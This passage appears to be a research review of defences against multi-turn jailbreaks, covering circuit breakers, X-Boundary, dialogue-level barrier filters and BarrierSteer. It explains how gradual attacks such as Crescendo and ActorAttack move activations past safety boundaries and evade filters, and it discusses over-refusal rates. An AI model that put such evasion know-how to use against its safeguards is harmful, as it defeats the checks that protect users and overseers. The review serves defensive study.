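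Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the 54.2% with the 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported, and conclude that the protection does not generalise well to multi-turn attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests and judges differ and a gradual attack gets many more chances to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, warns that a higher success rate may simply reflect a larger search budget. If each of 20 messages had an independent 3.8% chance of working, the attack would succeed 54% of the time (1 − 0.962²⁰). The match with the measured rate is a coincidence, since messages in a conversation are far from independent, but the calculation shows that the difference between the two rates is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

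Comparing the two models under the same attack is more informative. Circuit breaking reduced the average success rate of single-turn attacks by 90%, but Crescendo's by only 16%. The same crude adjustment for the number of tries gives Crescendo a success rate per message of 5.0% without circuit breakers and 3.8% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. This comparison is stronger evidence than the headline figures that the protection transferred poorly.

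### One response with more or less history

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful attacks on the protected model. They carried out the attacks by hand because the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success.

A conversation is a sequence p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ, where each p is a user's message and each r is the model's reply. The last reply, rₙ, contains the harmful material. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed the last k exchanges back through the model for different values of k, from k = 1 (only pₙ and rₙ) to k = n (the whole conversation). Each time, they recorded activations only at the tokens of rₙ. Those tokens were the same in every run, so any change in their activations came from the text before them.

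They measured the change with probes, small neural networks trained on 2,400 single exchanges from the circuit breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set. The probes labelled each response token as belonging to one set or the other. Their input came from the last layer of the original model and from layer 20 of the protected model, where Zou and colleagues had applied the rerouting loss. On held-out single-turn tokens, probe accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the protected one.

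These accuracies are probably inflated. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the data randomly by token, so tokens from one reply could fall in both the training and the test data. A probe could then score well on the test tokens by recognizing the topic or style of a reply it was trained on. Splitting the data by conversation would have been a harder test.

In both models, the share of rₙ's tokens that the probes marked as harmful tended to fall as k increased, usually with most of the drop between k = 1 and k = 2. When the whole conversation was included, the response lay closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data. A conversation about firearms did not show the sharp early drop, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its content may lie outside the range of the harmful training examples. Firearms was also the only objective for which attacks succeeded more often against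 the protected model than against the original (62.5% against 52.9%), but there were so few attempts that the difference may be due to chance.

The size of the first drop should also be read with some caution. The last message of a gradual attack often refers back to earlier ones and makes little sense alone, so k = 1 pairs a detailed answer with a question that would hardly prompt it. Part of the change at k = 2 may come from restoring an ordinary conversation. In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful objective and left rₙ unchanged. The share of tokens marked as harmful was consistently much higher than with the full conversation.

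Their plots suggest the same conclusion but are weaker evidence than the probes. They used principal component analysis to project the activations onto the two directions along which the data vary most. In the protected model, the harmful and harmless training sets formed separate clusters, and the response mostly overlapped the harmless cluster when the full conversation came before it. In the original model, even the two training sets barely separated, and the two directions captured only 6.7% of the variance. A plot that leaves out 93% of the variance can easily hide or exaggerate a difference, whereas the probes used all 4,096 numbers in each activation.

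### Merging the history and masking the replies

A conversation might affect rₙ through its format, because the chat markers attribute the earlier replies to the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by putting the whole history into a single user message. The share of tokens marked as harmful stayed nearly the same. When the protected model wrote a new response to the merged message, it produced harmful output in four of five cases and refused in the firearms case. At least for these measurements, the content of the history therefore matters much more than its division into turns, and a defence that only looked for long conversations would miss the same content in a single message.

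Bullwinkel and colleagues next blocked attention to the model's earlier replies, so that the final response could still draw on the user's messages. In some conversations the share marked as harmful went up, so the model's own replies had been moving its later activations towards the harmless region. In others the masking made much less difference, and they suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for the shift there. Five conversations are too few to show which pattern is more common.

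### What moved the activations

These experiments show that preceding text can move a fixed harmful response across a boundary fitted to single exchanges. They don't show whether the probe has stopped ranking harmful responses above harmless ones or only needs a new threshold. A new threshold would be enough if harmless responses late in a conversation move just as far in the same direction. Testing this would require re-encoding harmless conversations in the same way, but Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their five attacks only with single-turn data.

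Sheta, Deuja and colleagues did include ordinary conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), but they studied a different internal signal. Their detector takes a user's text, appends the start of a compliant reply, and calculates the gradient, which is how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares this gradient with a typical one for unsafe requests. They tested how well the detector separated 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, taken from Li and colleagues' dataset, from 2,000 real conversations of similar length. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.810 when the detector scored one user message at a time and kept the highest score, and 0.738 when it scored all the messages together.

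Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which harmless text adds its own gradients and masks the unsafe one. Dilution would plausibly explain the Bullwinkel result too, but more context does not weaken the signal in every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was higher for the full history (0.591) than for single messages (0.561).

On 149 successful Crescendo attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUC was 0.502 with single messages and 0.305 with groups of three. In groups of three, the attacks tended to score lower than ordinary conversations, so this detector, at least, failed to rank them correctly. But it was given only the user's messages, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the model's response, where the harmful content usually appears.

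Harmless history alone doesn't seem enough to cause a large shift. In the *ALTSTEER* experiment described earlier, one harmless exchange before an explicit harmful request lowered the rate at which the refusal signal fired by only 3.5 percentage points. But the experiment tested only a single exchange, and the final message in a gradual attack may contain nothing explicit. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation that each message lacks an obviously harmful context, so the model stays in the harmless region and keeps complying until it has everything it needs to write the harmful response.

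Husieva and Alvarez reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness, because separability rose over the course of an attack. But they measured the end of the user's message instead of the response, and their best directions came from final turns rather than single exchanges. They also found that harmfulness directions aligned only weakly with the directions separating successful attacks from failed ones, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply.

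The probes in the Bullwinkel study may also have detected style or subject rather than harm. The harmful training examples were short requests and replies written by an uncensored model, while the harmless ones came largely from general instructional conversations. A long, informative conversation would disrupt a probe that relied on these differences, even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that the difference in activations still reveals a gap that defences need to cover. They recommend that defences also target multi-turn representations, as other researchers had already begun to do by retraining circuit breakers on multi-turn data.

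Testing the causal claim would require an intervention, such as moving the activations of a late response back towards the harmful region to see whether the circuit breakers then engage. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not do this. They also studied only successful attacks, so they could not check whether failed ones showed a smaller shift. An easier first step would be to repeat Zou and colleagues' cosine comparison on the final response of a gradual attack. If the original and protected models' activations still pointed the same way at layer 20, the rerouting had not happened. If they were perpendicular and the protected model still wrote harmful text, the assumption that rerouting stops such output would be wrong.

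## X-Boundary and training on multi-turn dialogues

If a boundary fitted to single exchanges fails in longer conversations, the obvious remedy is to train on longer conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, tried this with five training methods: three standard ones, circuit breaking, and a new method called X-Boundary. On three open models, all five reduced the success of attacks, even those that had supplied no training data. The models also refused more harmless questions, though the increase was fairly small with X-Boundary. Other researchers have since found that X-Boundary helps, but often by less than Lu, Liu and colleagues reported.

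### Boundary-safe questions and the three losses

Lu and colleagues call questions boundary-safe when they are harmless but their activations lie close to those of harmful requests. One example is "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?", which mentions an illegal drug.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found the same closeness with probes. They trained probes that accurately separated 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary harmless ones. But when given harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse, the probes classified them much like malicious ones. A defence that disrupts everything on the harmful side of such a boundary will also disrupt answers to many harmless questions.

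X-Boundary adds a third loss to the two used in circuit breaking. The erase loss is circuit breaking's rerouting loss under another name. The retain loss again holds the activations of safe text in place, but the safe text now includes helpful answers to boundary-safe questions. The separate loss is new:

L_separate = ReLU(cos(v, u))

Here v is the trained model's activation on a refusal, and u is the frozen model's activation on a boundary-safe answer. The loss pushes v to be perpendicular to u.

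The separate loss does not involve harmful replies. Lu and colleagues reason that the other two losses will move harmful replies to where the refusals are, so that moving refusals away from boundary-safe answers moves harmful replies away too. The formulas don't guarantee this, because the erase loss doesn't specify a new direction. In an example from a model that reasons at length before answering, the harmful reasoning turned into gibberish. Lu and colleagues used hand-written rules to detect gibberish and substitute a refusal.

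Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses. The weights follow the circuit-breaking schedule, and the separate loss always has the same weight as the erase loss.

The paper also includes a theorem, but it concerns the speed of training rather than transfer, and it is false as stated in the preprint. It says that if activations fall into n clusters of radius at most Δ, the average distance between two random samples of m activations is below 48Δ, for any m up to n/(4Δ²). Put half the activations at 0 and half at 1, which gives two clusters of radius 0.001 or less. Two single activations drawn at random are then 0.5 apart on average, not less than 0.048. (Training did converge faster in practice, by 26% on Llama-3 and 18% on Qwen2.5.)

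### The source of the training dialogues

All the multi-turn training data came from one attack method, ActorAttack. Lu and colleagues started from an existing set of 1,680 dialogues, whose creators had filtered out requests that overlap with HarmBench. Because some of the training methods need harmful replies as well as refusals, Lu and colleagues also put the ActorAttack questions to another model and kept the replies that a classifier judged harmful.

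They then tested the trained models with ActorAttack, Crescendo and a third multi-turn jailbreak, RedQueen. The training data has the same style of attack as ActorAttack, so only Crescendo and RedQueen test whether the training transfers to a new style.

According to the appendix, Lu and colleagues' circuit-breaking data paired each harmful reply with a corresponding single-turn question instead of the conversation that had produced it. X-Boundary's erase loss uses the same pairs. So both methods seem to have trained on the kind of reply that a multi-turn attack obtains, but without the conversation history, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found moves the reply's activations. Only supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization clearly trained on whole attack dialogues.

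### Five methods on three models

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write refusals in the attack dialogues. Preference optimization makes a refusal more likely relative to a harmful reply. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on harmful replies, making them less likely. The table gives attack success rates for each method and over-refusal rates on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. All figures are percentages.

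| Model | Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | PHTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 13.67 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 57.33 |
| | Preference optimization | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 41.00 |
| | Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 35.33 |
| | Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 52.00 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 28.67 |
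| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 5.60 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 21.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 53.67 |
| | Preference optimization | 38.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 32.33 |
| | Gradient ascent | 38.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 85.33 |
| | Circuit breaking | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 43.67 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 15.00 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 13.00 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 58.67 |
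| | Preference optimization | 44.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 37.67 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 71.33 |
| | Circuit breaking | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 50.00 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 26.33 |

Circuit breaking and X-Boundary gave similar protection on all three models, but over-refusal was 23 to 29 percentage points lower with X-Boundary. X-Boundary also left general ability almost intact. Llama-3's scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by about 0.4 points each. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the same model's score on a coding test by 5 points.

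Small differences in the Crescendo column mean little. Every rate there is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per model. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%.

The comparison also favours X-Boundary because no other method trained on boundary-safe questions. When Lu and colleagues added these questions to circuit breaking on Llama-3, without the separate loss, average over-refusal across four test sets fell from 35% to 20%. Adding the separate loss lowered it to 15%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the added questions. By the same calculation, the share was roughly 60% for Qwen and two thirds for Mistral.

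The benefit of adding boundary-safe questions does not always transfer to other test sets either. Lu and colleagues took theirs from the same source as OR-Bench, one of the four test sets. On Qwen, adding them cut over-refusal on OR-Bench from 34% to 6.33%. On OKTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, over-refusal rose slightly, from 26% to 28.33%, and fell to 16.67% only with the separate loss. Attack success also tends to rise with the number of boundary-safe questions, which limits how many a developer can add to reduce over-refusal.

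### Attack success and over-refusal together

A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by making the model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of circuit breaking that cut average attack success on Llama-3 to 5.5%, but the model then refused 76% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

A rough calculation can show whether a method has done more than make a model reluctant to answer. With circuit breaking, the share of PHTest prompts that Llama-3 answered fell from 86.33% to 48%. If ActorAttack's success rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have dropped from 58.5% to 32.5%. It actually dropped to 16.5%, so circuit breaking also helped the model tell attacks from harmless questions. X-Boundary does better still, because by the same calculation its over-refusal would have lowered ActorAttack's success rate only to 48%.

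Gradient ascent on Qwen fails this check. The share of PHTest prompts the model answered fell from 94.4% to 14.67%. That drop implies a 12% success rate for ActorAttack, but the measured rate was 38%. The training made the model much more likely to refuse a harmless question that looks suspicious than to resist an attack.

Over-refusal rates also miss some failures. The four test sets contain only single prompts, so they can't show whether a model refuses harmless questions late in a long conversation, where a multi-turn defence seems most likely to go wrong. *AnchorRep* (2026) points out that methods that alter activations can also make a model respond to harmless prompts with garbled text. Such text is neither a successful attack nor an explicit refusal, so the paper measures it separately. The general ability tests that Lu and colleagues ran would reveal widespread garbling, but not garbling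 confined to sensitive subjects.

### The effect of the added data on new attacks

To find out what the ActorAttack data contributed, Lu and colleagues also trained circuit breakers on the original single-turn data alone. On Llama-3, adding the ActorAttack data cut Crescendo's success rate from 18% to 10% and RedQueen's from 5% to 0.5%. Both rates also fell on the other two models (Crescendo from 30% to 12% on Qwen, for example), so the benefit extended to attacks other than the one that supplied the data.

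However, single-turn training had already produced more than half of the total reduction in both new attacks' success rates on all three models. On Llama-3, for example, it cut Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 18%. The added material mattered most for ActorAttack itself, especially on Qwen, where single-turn training lowered the success rate only from 76% to 63% and the added material lowered it to 15.5%.

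The added material also roughly doubled over-refusal on PHTest for Llama-3 and Mistral, and tripled it for Qwen, so the lower success of new attacks might reflect a general reluctance to answer. X-Boundary's results are evidence against this explanation, because it had slightly lower average over-refusal on all three models than circuit breaking on single-turn data, and lower success rates for all three attacks. X-Boundary seems to have made the models better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ActorAttack material from the effects of the boundary-safe questions and the separate loss.

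Protection carried over less well in reasoning models. On two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RedQueen attacks still succeeded 27% and 36% of the time after X-Boundary training, down from 58.5% and 60.5%. Lu and colleagues report the same over-refusal rates for both models on all four test sets, which is probably a copying error, so it is hard to know how the training affected over-refusal.

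### Different attackers and judges

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a 54.2% success rate for Crescendo against a Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, and Lu and colleagues measured 10% after adding multi-turn data to the training. The added data accounts for only 8 of the 44 percentage points between these results, because Lu and colleagues measured 18% with circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data.

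The rest comes from differences between the experiments. With no added defence, Crescendo succeeded against Llama-3-8B 64.2% of the time in one study and 34% in the other. A language model carries out the Crescendo attack, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. Comparing how much a defence reduces the success rate within each study is safer but still imperfect, because a defence that stops a weak attacker may not stop a strong one.

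### Independent tests of X-Boundary

*NEXUS* (2025) introduces a new multi-turn attack and tests the released X-Boundary models against that attack and two others. On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary reduced Crescendo's success rate from 60% to 37%, ActorAttack's from 79% to 39.1%, and the new attack's from 98.4% to 55.9%. Results on Mistral were similar.

X-Boundary beat the released circuit breakers in every case, but its protection was much weaker than in the original tests by Lu and colleagues. It reduced Crescendo's success rate by 38%, compared with 71% in those tests. Even ActorAttack, the source of the training material, succeeded more than twice as often as Lu and colleagues had reported. The circuit breakers reduced Crescendo's success rate by 21%, close to the 16% that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, so X-Boundary's weaker results are probably not specific to this test.

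In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a result closer to the original. Their benchmark contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful aims. On Llama-3.1-8B, X-Boundary cut the success rate from 62.1% to 18.1%, a reduction of 71%. The result is probably better partly because the benchmark fixes the attacker's messages in advance, while the attacks in *NEXUS* can adapt to the model's replies. Song and colleagues also selected messages that had worked on a group of ordinary models, which may exaggerate the benefit of any defence that changes a model's behaviour. Neither test measured X-Boundary's over-refusal.

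Lu and colleagues describe X-Boundary's performance against single-turn attacks as state of the art in the final version of their paper. Zhang and colleagues retrained X-Boundary on single-turn data and tested it on single-turn attacks. The retrained version did well on Mistral, where average attack success fell from 46% to 11%, while over-refusal rose from 14% to 27%. With circuit breaking, attack success was 9% and over-refusal was 37%.

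In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, X-Boundary lowered attack success only slightly, from 13.7% to 11.3%, while circuit breaking lowered it to 7.5%. Neither method made much difference on Qwen. Lu and colleagues got large reductions on a similar Qwen model, so the training settings may partly explain the weak results. Zhang and colleagues used X-Boundary as a baseline for their own method, and researchers often put less effort into tuning baselines.

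### Other defences trained on dialogues

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested other defences against a wider range of attacks. One defence was Red-Queen-Guard, which its developers trained with preference optimization on RedQueen dialogues. RedQueen was not among the seven attacks tested, so the results measure how well the defence transfers to other attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Red-Queen-Guard cut ActorAttack's success rate from 45% to 9.2%, but that of another attack, ICON, only from 86.7% to 80%. The model's rate of full compliance with harmless prompts also fell, from 93% to 78.8%.

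Miah and colleagues got better results by training on five attacks. Their method, TRACE, trains the model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply, weighing a harmless interpretation of what the user wants against a harmful one. The training data included 4,000 attack conversations and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. The harmless ones are in effect multi-turn versions of boundary-safe questions.

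On requests not seen in training, the average success rate of the five attacks used in training fell from 79% to 12.5%. For two attacks not used in training, it fell from 64.6% to 19.6%. These are reductions of 84% and 70%, so most of the protection carried over to the new attacks. Compliance with harmless prompts stayed at 93%. TRACE relies on written reasoning rather than a boundary in representation space, so these results don't show that X-Boundary would transfer equally well if it were trained on five attacks, but that would be easy to test.

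## Boundaries that take the whole dialogue as input

Circuit breaking and X-Boundary change the protected model and rely on its attention to carry the history forward. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and give the history to a separate classifier, which decides whether each new message reaches the model. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) uses ideas from control theory to build such a filter, and proves a theorem about when a conversation stays safe. The theorem guarantees less than it appears to. The filter did well in the paper's own tests, but in a later test it stopped some attacks almost completely and others hardly at all.

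### A state for the conversation

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep machines out of danger. A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the car can always stay safe. In a dialogue, the danger comes from the user's next message, so Hu and colleagues call a state safe if no message the user might plausibly send would produce a harmful reply.

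The filter uses a small, separate model to convert each message into a sentence embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the message's meaning. The boundary lies in a space built from these embeddings. Because the filter does not use the protected model's activations, it also works with commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

Let uₖ be the embedding of the user's k-th message and zₖ the embedding of the reply. Two small neural networks, f and g, model the conversation:

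xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), zₖ ≈ g(xₖ, uₖ), x₀ = 0

The vector xₖ is the state. Training makes g predict the replies as closely as possible, so the state must retain whatever helps predict them. A third network, the safety predictor h (not the h of the domain adaptation bounds), takes the previous state and the new message and estimates the probability of each harm score, from 1 to 5, that a judge might give the reply. Only a score of 5 counts as harmful.

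h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(5) − max[P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4)]

The filter blocks the message if h + η is 0 or more, where η is a safety margin. If P(5) is 0.3 and no other score has a probability above 0.2, h is at least 0.1, so the filter blocks the message even though the reply has a predicted 70% chance of being harmless.

Here is how three turns might go, with invented scores and η = 0:

1. The state starts at x₀ = 0. The first message scores h(x₀, u₁) = −0.6, so it goes through to the model, and the state becomes x₁ = f(x₀, u₁).
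2. The second message scores h(x₁, u₂) = −0.2. It also goes through, and the state becomes x₂ = f(x₁, u₂).
3. The third message scores h(x₂, u₃) = 0.1. The filter blocks it, the model never receives it, and the state stays at x₂ while the user tries something else.

If u₃ had been the opening message, it might have scored h(x₀, u₃) = −0.3 and passed the filter. The filter can therefore respond to a build-up that a classifier of single messages would miss.

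The model's replies shape f and g during training, but afterwards the state depends only on what the user has written. If one model refuses the second message and another answers it in detail, the filter assigns both conversations the same state.

### The theorem and its premises

Let Uₖ be the set of messages that a user might plausibly send at turn k. The neural barrier function is the score of the worst of them, plus the margin:

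φₖ(x) = η + max over u in Uₖ of h(x, u)

A state x is in the safe set if φₖ(x) is below 0. The theorem states that a conversation stays safe if two conditions hold at every turn:

φₖ(xₖ₋₁) < 0

φₖ₊₁(f(xₖ₋₁, u)) < 0 for every u in Uₖ

The conditions require that no message the user could send now would produce harm, and that no message on the next turn would either, whichever one they send now. They have to hold again at each turn, so meeting them at turn 2 doesn't rule out a failure at turn 10.

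The theorem applies only if f describes the conversation correctly. An engineer can usually get a car's equations of motion from physics, but Hu and colleagues learned f from conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old commercial model. They assume that the same user messages lead to consistent replies. That assumption is doubtful even for one model, and more so for a filter that protects many. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in some conversations the model's own replies helped move its later activations towards the harmless region, and the filter doesn't receive those replies as input.

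The proof also assumes that the predicted harm score is the true one, so a reply counts as safe if 5 is not the most likely score. Any successful attack on a filtered model shows that this inference can fail, because each message that reached the model had a score below −η. With the filter in place, 26% of Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

The hardest premise to satisfy concerns Uₖ, since nobody can list every message that a user might plausibly send. To avoid having to, Hu and colleagues use a corollary that assumes the messages in recorded attacks are the worst possible, which is the transfer assumption again. If so, the maximum over Uₖ is just the score of the recorded message, and training only has to handle the attacks in the data. A new attack method may use worse messages than any in the training data, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

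The assumption also fits gradual attacks poorly. It requires each message to be the most dangerous one the user could send at that turn, but a gradual attack opens with much milder messages.

Even with this assumption, the corollary is false as stated. Suppose the user can send either of two messages, a or b, on each of two turns. On the first turn, a scores −0.6 and b scores −0.8. The second-turn scores depend on both messages:

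| First message | Second message | Second-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | −0.5 |
| a | b | −0.9 |
| b | a | −0.9 |
| b | b | 0.5 |

A recorded conversation in which the user sent a twice meets every requirement, because a is the worst opening message, the worst message to send after a, and the worst to send before a. Both of its scores are negative, so the corollary implies that no choice of messages leads to harm, but sending b twice does. The proof wrongly assumes that if each of two messages is the worst choice given the other, together they are the worst pair. Sending b twice resembles a gradual attack, since b looks milder than a at first and becomes dangerous only on the second turn.

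In use, the filter would still block the second b, because it scores each message as it arrives and never computes the maximum over Uₖ. The theory affects the filter only through training, where one loss pushes h below 0 on all but the last three turns of each recorded attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when attacks become dangerous, and they chose three because it worked best overall. On GPT-3.5-turbo with η = 0, ActorAttack succeeded 13.5% of the time when they left out the last three turns, 19.5% with four and 44.5% with two.

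### New models, new attacks and harmless questions

The training conversations came from four multi-turn attack methods, including ActorAttack and Crescendo, run against GPT-3.5-turbo. The tests used 200 HarmBench requests. With η = 0.001, the filter cut ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%, and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26%. On GPT-5, ActorAttack's rate fell from 35.5% to 4%, and Crescendo's from 35% to 15%. The transfer to new models is encouraging but not very surprising, since the filter's scores don't depend on which model it protects.

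The filter lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, where Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as a wrong answer. With η = 0.001, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66% to 46.7%. Five models each lost between 28% and 30% of their original score, so the filter seems to have blocked nearly three in ten questions. With η = 0, they lost only about 2%. More than a quarter of the questions must therefore have scored between −0.001 and 0, on a scale from −1 to 1.

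This is a threshold failure of the kind described earlier. A likely cause is that the training data contained only jailbreak attempts, so all the examples of safe turns came from those conversations, and few of them resemble a question about anatomy or contract law. The problem was barely visible on XSTest, an over-refusal test similar to PHTest, where Llama-3's refusal rate rose only from 7.8% to 9.6%. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

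They also retrained the filter without some of the attacks. When they left ActorAttack out of the training data, it succeeded 6.5% of the time against Llama-3 with the filter, compared with 12% against a model fine-tuned on the same data to refuse. When they also left out a second attack, Opposite-day, ActorAttack's success rates rose to 17.5% and 18%, a difference of one request out of 200. Both were well below the undefended rate of 42.5%, so much of the protection carried over to unseen attacks. Opposite-day itself succeeded 15% of the time against the filter and 21% against the fine-tuned model. The filter also reduced the success of RedQueen, which was never in the training data, though less so in longer conversations.

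Another test was meant to represent an attacker who knows about the filter. At each turn, the attacker generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest h. Crescendo's success rate on the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 43% to 43.5%. But the filter blocks messages with a high h, so an attacker trying to evade it would send the candidate with the lowest h. This result is therefore weak evidence about deliberate evasion.

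### The later test of the released filter

Miah and colleagues included the released filter in their comparison of defences on Llama-3.1-8B, with η = 0. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | In the filter's training data | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0 | 7.5 |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| ICON | No | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| AMA | No | 48.3 | 31.7 |
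| FITD | No | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | No | 98.3 | 87.4 |
| X-Teaming | No | 90.8 | 85.8 |

Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some attack styles and fails on others, which fairly describes the results on the five unseen attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 81% to 57% across all five, but only from 80% to 70% excluding ICON.

The Crescendo result needs a different explanation, because the filter had been trained on Crescendo. The attack's success rate fell by 19%, and Hu and colleagues had already found almost the same reduction on Llama-3-8B at the same margin (20%, from 45% to 36%). The later test therefore reproduced an existing weakness. Whether an attack was in the training data is a poor guide to whether the filter stops it.

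A larger margin would probably have helped. In the original tests, raising η to 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 36% to 18%, but that setting also blocked many exam questions. Even with η = 0, the share of PHTest prompts that the model fully answered fell from 93.2% to 82.5%.

### Curved and flat boundaries in activation space

Sentence embeddings leave out what the protected model has computed about the conversation. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which instead applies a barrier function to the model's activations while it writes a reply. The activation xₜ at each new token depends on the whole conversation through attention. The barrier function is a neural network b, trained to output positive values for activations from safe replies and negative values for those from harmful ones. When b(xₜ) is negative, BarrierSteer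 changes the activation.

To see how, let s = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ be the change in activation from the previous token to this one. BarrierSteer replaces s with the nearest step u that satisfies

∇b · u + α·b(xₜ) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and α sets the strength of the correction. If s already satisfies the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is

u = s + λ∇b, with λ = −(∇b · s + α·b(xₜ)) / ‖∇b‖²

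If the boundary is flat, ∇b is the same everywhere and every correction points along one fixed safety direction, whereas the direction depends on where the activation is if the boundary is curved.

Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with SaP, an earlier method that encloses the safe region with 30 flat surfaces. They trained both defences on replies to nine single-turn attack methods and tested them on the same methods with new harmful requests. On Ministral-8B, the average attack success rate was 51.2% with no defence, 23.9% with SaP and 0.8% with BarrierSteer. However, SaP also uses a different correction rule and different features, so its flat surfaces may not explain the gap.

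A second experiment better isolates the effect of the boundary's shape. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and then replaced each network with a linear probe trained on the same data. The undefended model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts. The rate was 2.9% with the probes' flat boundaries and 0.9% with the networks' curved ones, so flat boundaries achieved about nine tenths of the reduction that curved ones did. The rule for combining the barriers mattered more than their shape. When the method used only the two most violated barriers at each token, the rate was 10.6% even with curved boundaries.

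The best combining rule may owe some of its success to sheer force. It merges the barriers into one:

B(x) = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb₁₄(x)))

For large κ, B is close to the smallest of the 14 values. But this experiment used κ = 0.01, and if all 14 barriers have the same value, B is lower than that value by ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. Unless the barrier values are in the hundreds, B is far below zero whenever the method applies a correction, and the correction is very large. The experiment also used a strength of α = 1, which made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts in another experiment with different barriers. Tran and colleagues report only harmful reply rates for the comparison of flat and curved boundaries, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from recognising harm and how much from disrupting the model's output.

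### A boundary under an attack it was not trained on

Tran and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. None of the training data came from this attack. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Nine training attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, SaP | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
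|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The curved boundaries did better than SaP on every model, but a near-perfect score on familiar attacks did not predict how well they blocked adaptive ones. On Gemma, BarrierSteer blocked every familiar attack but let through more than half of the adaptive ones.

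The settings behind these figures are also unclear. The paper gives α = 0.01 for the main comparison, but for every model except Qwen, the results match those it reports for α = 0.1 when testing different values of α. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral, compared with 19.6% in the main comparison. On Gemma it succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

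BarrierSteer also has a theorem, which shows that under local assumptions each correction multiplies the violation of the barrier by at most e^(−α), a reduction of at least about 10% for α = 0.1. The theorem covers the learned barrier rather than the text, and Tran and colleagues answer "No" to the question of whether the method gives a worst-case safety guarantee.

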